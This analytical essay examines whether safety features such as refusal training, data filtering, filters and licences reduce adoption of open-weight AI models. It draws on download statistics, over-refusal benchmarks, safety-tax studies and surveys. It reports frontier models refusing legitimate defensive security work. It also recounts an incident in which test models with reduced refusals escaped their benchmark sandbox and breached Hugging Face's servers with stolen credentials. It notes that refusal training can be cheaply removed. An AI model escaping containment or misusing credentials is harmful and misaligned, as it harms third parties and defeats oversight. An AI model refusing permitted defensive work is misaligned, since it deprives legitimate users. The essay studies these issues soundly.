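# Do safety features hold back the adoption of open-weight AI models?

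## Open-weight models, their safety features and how adoption is counted

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it answers a request. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Developers usually release open-weight models in base families, which other people build on. The best known are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

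Open-weight is a weaker term than open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Users of models without this disclosure can alter them but cannot inspect or redo the choices behind them, so "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream", in the words of the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

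Developers decide how much safety to build into an open-weight model. If users avoid models with more safety features, developers lose adopters by adding them and have a reason to add fewer. If users don't mind these features, developers don't have that reason, and if users prefer them, developers have a reason to add more.

### From developer to user

A new Qwen model becomes public when Alibaba uploads its weights to the Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The Hub had 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs it. Within days, other people modify the model. Some make quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model can run on an ordinary computer, with a small loss of accuracy. Others make fine-tunes, which are versions trained further for a purpose such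 as medical coding or role-play. A hosting company may load the model onto its servers and sell access to it. An application developer then builds a product on the hosted service or on a downloaded copy, and the product's users may never learn which model it uses.

Intermediaries play a large part in distributing open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. By mid-2026, Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds, was the third-largest source of derivative models on the Hub, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research.

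Nobody can recall a model once it has spread this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which is downloaded over three million times a month, according to the paper.

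### Safety features and how easily they come off

A safety feature, for present purposes, is anything a developer adds to limit harmful use. There are five main kinds.

| Safety feature | How it works | Who bears the cost | How a downstream user gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline requests judged harmful | The developer, and users whose legitimate requests the model declines | Retrains the model cheaply, or downloads a copy that someone else has altered |
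| Data filtering | The developer removes material from the training data so that the model never learns it | The developer, and users who needed the harmless knowledge that went with it | Has to teach the model the missing material or supply it with each request |
| External filter | A separate program screens requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | Leaves the filter off |
| Licence term | The licence forbids certain uses | Firms that have to check and comply | Ignores it, at some legal risk |
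| Gated access | Users accept conditions, identify themselves or wait before they can download | Users, in time and privacy; the developer, in reach | Finds a copy that someone has uploaded elsewhere |

People who want to remove a model's refusal training can do so quickly. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Researchers have tried to harden models against this, but the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes the results as immature and reports that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse them. Casper and colleagues give a slightly more favourable assessment. Developers often report that their defences survive thousands of steps of hostile retraining (a step is one round of adjustment to the weights), but independent testers defeat them in several hundred at most. The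 stronger defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

The main drawback of refusal training for users is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless or legitimate request. For example, it might refuse to answer a toxicologist's question about lethal doses. Hobbyists can avoid this by switching to an uncensored model, a version modified to remove or weaken refusals. Over-refusal can be a much bigger problem for a hospital that has approved only the official release, because it cannot switch as easily.

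Data filtering is harder to reverse, though how much harder is disputed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in the two-stage version a small classifier then reviewed them, which took less than 1% of the computing power of the whole training run. The team deliberately over-filtered, and its strictest filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training set, many of them harmless, yet scores on unrelated abilities did not fall. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the best competing defences. They could still use the dangerous information when someone included it in the request, as a search tool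 would. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering makes models hard to alter at all. In their tests on the same models, the filtered version's advantage could vanish or reverse.

Casper and colleagues add two reservations. Even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker's main obstacle could be finding suitable training text, and nobody knows how hard that is. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general dispositions such as toxicity. A developer who gets the filtering wrong may not find out until the end of a long training run, and then has to pay for another.

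Developers can leave the cost of external filters to deployers, who can avoid it by not adding the filters. OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some companies will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products.

Licence terms and gates affect a fairly small share of downloads. In the sample of heavily downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues annotated, licences with an acceptable-use policy covered 9.7% of downloads in 2025, and 31.2% went to models with no documented licence. Gated models, including Llama, made up about 3.6%. Sokhansanj notes that third parties who host copies of a gated model on the Hub need not ask for the login that the original host required. Developers can also open access in stages, first to a small group of testers and later to everyone, which delays adoption but gives them time to find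 problems while they can still fix them.

### Who the adopters are

Hobbyists run models on their own machines, usually as quantized copies, and don't have to justify their choice to anyone. Application developers need a model that does what their product requires, and an unexpected refusal can break the product. Some of these developers are sizeable companies, such as the start-up Thinking Machines, which used only open-weight models for its Tinker service's model options.

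Large firms have lawyers and procurement rules, and they have reputations to protect. Hugging Face reports that over 30% of the Fortune 500 keep verified accounts on the Hub, though an account shows interest, not necessarily use. Researchers want access to the weights themselves, and some study safety. Casper and colleagues point to the independent safety work that followed the release of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

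Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. They can choose only from the models the company lists, so adoption figures for hosted models reflect hosts' caution about what to list as well as users' preferences.

These groups have different reasons to care about a safety feature and different ways to remove it. They also show up very differently in the data.

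### What the counts measure

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption, but the term is misleading. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub adds one to a model's total whenever a person or program requests a particular file, usually a small configuration file. A request that only checks the file's details also counts. For GGUF, a popular format for quantized copies, the Hub counts every file, so someone who copies a whole folder of them is counted several times. The Hub does not correct the totals for repeat visits by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*.

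Much of this traffic is automated. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, whose automated tests repeatedly fetch an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Hugging Face also attributes tens of millions of requests to coding agents. Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve it to any number of customers, and the Hub will show one download.

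Researchers correct for this in different ways. Longpre and colleagues used the Hub's internal logs, counted each user once per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, reasoning that most of that traffic is automatic. Lambert and Brand instead followed about 1,500 leading language models and filtered out abnormal spikes in the earlier data.

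Estimates of China's share of model downloads can vary widely with the counting method. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Hugging Face gives 41% for roughly the year 2025. In Lambert and Brand's figures, Chinese models account for 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion cumulative downloads up to March 2026, or 56%. These estimates cover different periods, include different models and use different rules for crediting downloads. For example, a download of a quantized Qwen model from lmstudio-community can count for lmstudio-community or for Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

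Whether to count modified versions toward the original model's family matters when measuring the effect of safety features. If someone downloads an uncensored version of Llama, the download counts toward Meta's family under one rule and toward the person who removed the safety features under the other. Under the first rule, a family with safety features could look popular partly because they are so easy to remove.

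People also download models from platforms other than the Hub. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed three billion downloads. That figure covers all platforms, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*, and TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that it is about a third more than the Hub recorded.

The second common measure, the number of derivative models, shows which models people build on. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so it is stronger evidence of commitment. But the count depends on uploaders naming the parent model correctly, leaves out everything that firms fine-tune in private, and is easy to inflate. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen's share in June 2024 mostly to spam. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, while Hugging Face counts 151,448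 on its Hub. About half of all models on the Hub have under 200 downloads, so many derivatives have very few users.

A third measure is the number of tokens served, where tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The usual source is OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models. Unlike downloads, tokens reflect actual use, but these counts leave out models that people run at home. Mozilla.ai, a software company that sells a tool for tracking such use, argues in its post *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that this omission hides most of the use of small models. Uncensored models also barely appear in this data. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025.

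Researchers disagree about how far to trust these figures. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data but decided against it because the platform's users and selection of models are too narrow. Lambert and Brand use it, and think the available measures correlate strongly and show the same trends. That may be true for the broad rise of Chinese models, but the measures can differ greatly for a single model family. By January 2026, Meta's share of OpenRouter tokens among each month's ten most used open models had fallen to zero. A month later, its Llama models still accounted for 11% of new derivatives.

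Only surveys can show people's reasons, such as whether a refusal put them off. But surveys miss people who do not respond, and people may be reluctant to admit that they use an uncensored model. Most people would take adoption to mean production use, in which a model runs as part of a live product. theCUBE Research, another analyst firm, reserves the phrase "real adoption" for this kind of use. Production use is the best measure in principle, but it has the least public data because companies seldom have to disclose it.

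### The question

The question is whether a given safety feature lowers a model's adoption compared with a version that lacks the feature but has the same capability, price and licence, and if so, among which users and by how much.

These conditions matter because, as Lambert and Brand observe, a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, and models under ten billion parameters take about three quarters of the downloads. A difference in adoption between a cautious model family and a permissive one may therefore reflect quality or size much more than safety. Data filtering removes a capability on purpose, so filtered and unfiltered models need to be equally capable only at what the filter did not target. Where the safety feature is a licence term, the rest of the licence has to match. Any estimate of lost adoption also needs a unit, because losing a tenth of hobbyist downloads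 is different from losing a tenth of corporate deployments.

A separate question is whether early adoption fixes later safety norms, meaning the level of safety that developers, hosts and users treat as the default. The worry is lock-in, where users stay with an early choice because switching is too hard, even if something better exists. Network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it, could strengthen lock-in. A safety feature might drive away many users this year without a lasting effect on norms if everyone changes models next year anyway. Losing even a few users could have a lasting effect if they are the people who write the tools and set the defaults that everyone else inherits.

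## The case that safety features cost adoption

In 2023 Eric Hartford released uncensored versions of several open-weight models, and so many people asked how he had done it that he wrote a blog post, *Uncensored Models*, to explain. The post also gives reasons for wanting such a model. One is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." A toaster or a car doesn't argue with its owner, and Hartford sees no reason why a model should.

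Another reason is that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. A novelist may need help with a character who commits murder, erotic role-play is legal, and someone can be curious about how a bomb works without wanting to build one. Hartford also objects to the values behind the refusals. Many open models of the time learned from ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up OpenAI's refusals. He thinks every political, religious or cultural group should have its own model, and that people building one need to start from a model without anyone else's rules.

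Hartford concedes that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and notes that this protects the company behind the chatbot legally and politically. His argument therefore implies that a developer who adds safety features will lose hobbyists and people who build their own systems, but not necessarily companies that serve the public. Some investors saw promise in the first group. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded work on uncensored models, as 404 Media reported, and complained that people behind open-source projects often lack the resources to maintain them.

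By 2026 a similar argument had entered the debate about competition with China. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. "We're only making ourselves less competitive," he wrote on X (quoted in Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). He also cited a developer who said that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the job (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026).

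In Sacks's version of the argument, users choose a rival model because it will do the job they need done, whether or not they dislike safety features in principle.

### The Hugging Face incident

Sacks was reacting to an intrusion at Hugging Face that began on July 11, 2026. An AI agent uploaded a dataset containing hidden commands, which ran on one of the company's servers. The agent collected credentials there and used them to move through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions.

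Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, and its security team then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the material to commercial frontier models, which were Claude Opus and Fable according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face says this happened because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

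The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on its own machines. The team used it to rebuild the timeline, trace the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

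Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems. For the test, it had reduced the models' refusals of cyberattack requests and turned off the usual filters. The models broke out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's database for the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face's complaint that no usage policy bound the attacker while safeguards blocked the defenders turned out to be accurate.

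After the incident, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem of the incident, argued in a post for the security training company SANS that defenders should test an open-weight model in advance rather than rely on asking a provider for an exception. If firms follow that advice, a few refusals during an emergency could lead to lasting adoption of open models.

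*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a similar experience soon afterwards, during a routine security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent that Ng had released with a colleague. The team first tried Claude Code running Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out possible attacks, then refused to go further, while Claude Code would continue only with a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, running inside OpenWorker itself. Ng could not think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code, and reported that several security officers had told him they shared this frustration.

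Beyond these anecdotes, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help cybersecurity defenders. It analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave an answer too vague to be useful in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. For requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, the rate reached 43.8%.

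The models refused requests more often when the student mentioned being authorised or on the defending team (21.8%, compared with 11.6% for other requests). When Campbell and colleagues reworded those requests to remove the statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. All three models date from 2024, so today's rates may be quite different, but the blocked requests at Hugging Face show that the problem persisted two years later.

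### Why closed models' losses prove less than they seem to

In these cases, people used open models instead of closed ones at least partly because of safety features. It doesn't follow that an open-weight model with strict safety features would lose users to a less strict one.

The main difficulty with this argument is that hosted services screen requests with an external filter, which users of an open-weight model can leave off. Anthropic explains that a separate classifier screens requests to Fable 5 and sends those on prohibited biology subjects to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Ng's team seems to have run into the cybersecurity equivalent. If that filter was the obstacle, Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse as often as other models and still have won Hugging Face's work.

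It is also unclear how permissive GLM-5.2 was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reports that Hugging Face ran it "without safety restrictions". In its own disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't mention removing any restrictions, only that the team ran the model on its own infrastructure. If the team used the official release, then a model with its original refusal training intact was good enough for a job that involved a lot of live attack code.

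The open models had other attractions too. Hugging Face valued keeping stolen credentials in-house, which would have been a reason to avoid a hosted model even if it had complied with the request. Ng wanted to show that his own open-source product worked. Kimi K3 also costs about a third as much as Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE.

Closed developers can also relax a safeguard for particular customers. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's guardrails were "still stricter than would be ideal", according to SC Media. In its framework for the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic said it expected to block penetration testing and similar work until it could limit access to "known good actors". Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a programme that relaxes safeguards for verified organisations working on systems they have permission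 to protect. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a similar scheme after the incident.

The developer of an open-weight model has to choose one level of refusal training for all users, including both students and criminals, and cannot loosen it later for a customer who complains. But a customer who is free to modify the model can loosen it without the developer's help.

Neither Hugging Face nor Ng compared a stricter open-weight model with a looser one of similar ability. Campbell and colleagues included only one open model and did not study whether the students would have switched after a refusal.

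### Over-refusal

A strict open-weight model could still lose users by refusing harmless requests or by becoming worse at other tasks, and researchers have measured both problems.

Researchers test for over-refusal with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 of these, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model gets a worse score the more of them it refuses. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. For OR-Bench, published in 2024, Cui and colleagues used a language model to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious, and other models to verify the results. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones. They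 also added 600 harmful prompts as a check.

The scores are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet refusals, because the prompts are written to provoke refusals. A model that refuses 10% of XSTest's safe prompts might refuse almost nothing in a week of normal use. The scores are more useful for comparing the same model before and after safety training.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Sun and colleagues compared their training method, also called SAVeR², with methods from other teams, including SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1. They measured over-refusal with XSTest and two similar tests, and safety with two sets of harmful prompts.

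| Version of the model | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused, average of three tests | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before added safety training | 3% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 42% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 10% | 22.3% | 96.1% |

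These results give Hartford's side a good deal of support. The original model answered nearly all the harmless prompts and about half of the harmful ones. Someone who asks only harmless questions would do better with it than with any of the versions that became much safer. RealSafe-R1 refused more than half of XSTest's safe prompts, which would be hard to tolerate in any product that deals with sensitive subjects.

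Results from Sun and colleagues also support the counterargument that better training can prevent many unnecessary refusals. They added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, and rewarded the model for reasoning about whether a request was safe, concluding that it was, and giving a useful answer. Refusals on XSTest fell from 42% to 10%, while the safety score fell by only about three points.

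The improvement was smaller on the FalseReject test, where the model still refused 39% of harmless prompts, down from 65%, even though the added training prompts came from the FalseReject collection. On average, it refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as the original model. A developer can remove a large part of over-refusal with a small loss of safety, but this takes extra data and training, and on this evidence some of the problem remains.

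These are research versions of a small model from January 2025. Large developers can spend far more on separating harmless requests from harmful ones, so their official releases may do much better.

### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Researchers have called this the alignment tax since a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Later studies found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. These losses could hurt adoption more than over-refusal does, because they also affect users who never ask about anything sensitive.

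In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model that another team had made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. The reasoning training had raised the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%.

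Huang and colleagues then tried to restore the model's safety by training it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which another team had compiled, the responses contained long chains of reasoning. Huang's team measured safety on 1,000 harmful questions that the model had not seen in training.

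| s1.1-32B | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

With DirectRefusal, the model became almost entirely safe but lost about half of its reasoning score and scored below the Qwen model it came from. Few people would choose such a model for difficult work. With SafeChain, the model lost seven points and still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

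The drop in test scores varied a lot between models. On the science test alone, a DeepSeek model lost only one point with SafeChain, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training, but they tested a fairly crude version of that process. Their safety data contained only harmful questions, with no mathematics or ordinary requests to help the model retain its other skills. DirectRefusal also trained the model to reason briefly and in the same way every time, which is bad for a model that relies on long reasoning. Some of the loss may therefore come from the format of the examples rather than from learning to refuse. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's own safety stage for R1 was meant to refine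 the model's reasoning at the same time.

Sun and colleagues define the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score rises. They test a more careful approach to that training. At each step, they calculate one adjustment to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. They also mix mathematics, coding and general questions into the training.

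The performance loss nearly disappeared. The seven-billion-parameter model's average on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 65.5% to 64.8%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's went from 73.4% to 73.8%. STAR-1 lowered the same two models' averages by about four and five points, respectively. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had found that earlier remedies reduced the loss but left a slight one, as happened here with the smaller model.

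A developer with enough skill and computing power can therefore probably avoid most of the performance loss from safety training. Small teams that add a quick round of refusal training to someone else's model may lose much more performance, which would give them good reason to skip that training.

### The race to the bottom

If safety features drive away adopters, each developer may try to offer fewer than its rivals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain how this could become a race to the bottom, though their concern was the speed of development, not users who prefer models with fewer restrictions.

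Testing and safety research take time and money. If several companies are working on similar systems and coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that cuts this work can expect to finish higher and its rivals lower, so the rivals have a reason to cut it too. When they all do, they end up in about the same positions as if they had all been careful, but their products are riskier than any of them wanted. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

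The argument depends on a first-mover advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be one in AI, since later entrants can often learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The advantage could be especially weak for open-weight models, because competitors can download and study a new release the day it appears.

They also argue that drug companies, which are in a hurry too, don't race to the bottom in the same way because regulation, legal liability and customers' demands have raised minimum safety standards to a level most people accept. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. The second point applies strongly to open-weight models, whose users mostly don't suffer if a stranger uses the same weights for fraud.

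Applying the race argument to adoption requires replacing speed with permissiveness and assuming that users leave stricter models for looser ones, which is the point in dispute. The argument can explain how a small loss of users might lead to a large loss of safety across the market, but it isn't evidence that stricter models lose users.

Competition over refusals is not always harmful. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem for companies but benefits their customers. Similarly, if developers competed only to reduce refusals of harmless requests, users would get better models and no one would be less safe. But removing refusals of all kinds is easier than teaching a model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, so developers under pressure may simply remove them all.

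*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more per round, with 2.4 units against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units.

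But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in two thirds of rounds had a 60% chance of losing everything.

Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two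 most detailed analyses, so the evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for imitation.

The experiment only loosely resembles the market for open-weight models. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from an AI model falls on others. Most importantly for adoption, the experiment had no users, and the reward for cutting safety was fixed in advance. A real developer's reward would depend on how many users prefer the less restricted model.

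## The case that safety features cost little or help

Stricter models may not lose many users to looser ones, for three reasons. Most adopters may choose models on other grounds, companies may want safety because they pay for accidents, and users who dislike refusals can often remove the refusals without switching to another model family.

### What adopters look for

*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports a survey of 1,048 people who build products with AI, about two thirds of them at organisations with fewer than 100 people. Respondents picked their top three considerations when choosing a model for production.

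| Consideration | Share picking it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy or quality | 67% |
| Agentic capabilities, such as operating other software | 53% |
| Cost | 53% |
| Privacy and data controls | 33% |
| Ecosystem and developer experience | 20% |
| Reliability | 20% |
| Enterprise support and compliance | 16% |
| Speed of response | 14% |
| Support for fine-tuning | 10% |
| Open weights | 5% |
| Other | 1% |

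The options did not include safety or refusals. Only 1% chose "other", so few respondents seem to have wanted either as an option. But engineers could have picked accuracy if their model refused too much, or compliance if they worried about harmful answers. The respondents also mostly had closed models in mind. Closed models were used by 94%, while 37% used open-weight models as released and 17% used open-weight models their own team had fine-tuned.

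A low ranking can also mean that most candidates are already good enough. Yaron suggests that once several models are reliable, teams choose among them on quality, capability and price, and the same could be true of safety. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, which covers the same survey, reports that 15% of respondents listed safety or policy violations among the things they monitor most closely in production. Asked for the biggest challenge in their AI systems, 15% named security and guardrails, compared with 20% for evaluation, the top answer. These builders worry about safety, but they seem to handle it with monitoring and guardrails around the model more than by choosing a safer model.

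Mozilla surveyed more than 950 developers for a 2026 report on open-source AI. Cost and privacy were their top reasons for choosing a model, and buyers also prioritised licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%). Licensing is relevant here because a licence term can be a safety feature. In Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (2025), Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued that the licences of Llama and Gemma were restrictive enough to stop some IT departments from approving the models. He has a stake in the argument, since he works on OLMo, a competing family with a permissive licence. Company lawyers may also object to a licence's commercial conditions but not to its ban on harmful uses.

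*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined which models people download, rather than what they say about their choices in surveys. Among 66,909 models on the Hugging Face Hub, all at least six months old, it compared the top tenth by monthly downloads with the bottom 80% on 31 features. The clearest differences were in documentation. Descriptions of popular models had a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for unpopular ones, and usually had more code examples and links to papers. Wu's team then trained a program to distinguish the two groups. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Documentation length contributed most to its accuracy, followed by model size.

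None of the 31 features describes how often a model refuses requests or what its developer removed from the training data, so the program can predict popularity fairly well without information about safety. Safety could still have a sizable effect, though, because the program identified only 44% of the popular models when it sorted models into the two groups. The results may also overstate the importance of documentation, since well-known developers probably write longer descriptions.

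People may not choose models on quality as much as they say. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested 500 models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and found that the popular ones were not necessarily better. A literature review, *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), concluded that a model's existing popularity affects selection more than its quality or maintenance does. If users rarely check which model performs best, few are likely to compare refusal rates before downloading. But they may notice refusals afterwards, since a refusal is much more obvious than a small difference in accuracy.

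This evidence makes it unlikely that safety features are a leading consideration for most professional developers. It is much weaker for hobbyists, and it can't rule out a modest effect, because nobody asked about refusals directly.

### Companies that pay for accidents

A lack of safety can rule a model out even when safety ranks low among a buyer's preferences. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a framework for choosing models, starts with the task, the model's size and running cost, and the licence. It then warns that even a technically strong model may be unsuitable if it brings unacceptable risks or doesn't meet compliance requirements. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, found that hobbyists favour cheap models, while companies will pay more for a model that is much better or that they trust more.

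Large companies say they worry about the risks of AI. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reports a 2025 survey of more than 700 technology leaders, of whom 62% were concerned about cybersecurity when using AI tools, 54% about regulatory compliance and 50% about infringing intellectual property. Their organisations were responding by tightening information security, getting outside evaluations of models and using guardrails to limit what a model can do. A company with these worries has reason to prefer a safer model, though refusal training would do little about some of them, such as copyright.

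Lambert says distrust kept many Western companies from using Qwen and DeepSeek models in 2025, even on their own servers, where the developers could not see any data. The companies feared the models' output, such as code with hidden security flaws, and no one could prove to them that it was safe. Lambert calls this evidence hearsay, and it concerns the developers' nationality more than any safety feature. Chinese models still accounted for more than half of the downloads that he and Brand later counted.

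A larger survey might suggest the same caution. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, more developers used open models than closed ones, but users of open models were less likely to have put them into production.

| | Open models | Closed models |
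|---|---|---|
| Developers using them | 79% | 71% |
| Of those users, share running them in production | 51% | 63% |
| Production share at small businesses | 53% | 54% |
| Production share at large enterprises | 57% | 73% |

About 40% of all the developers ran an open model in production and about 45% ran a closed one (multiplying the first two rows). The gap in production rates is widest at large enterprises, which have the most to lose from an accident. Someone who believes companies pay for safety could argue that these enterprises prefer closed models because those models come with filters, support and a supplier to hold responsible.

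SlashData gives a different explanation. Developers using open models complained most about the difficulty of deploying and scaling them, keeping them up to date, and managing the infrastructure and its cost. The provider of a closed model takes care of all this. Model performance was among the least common complaints.

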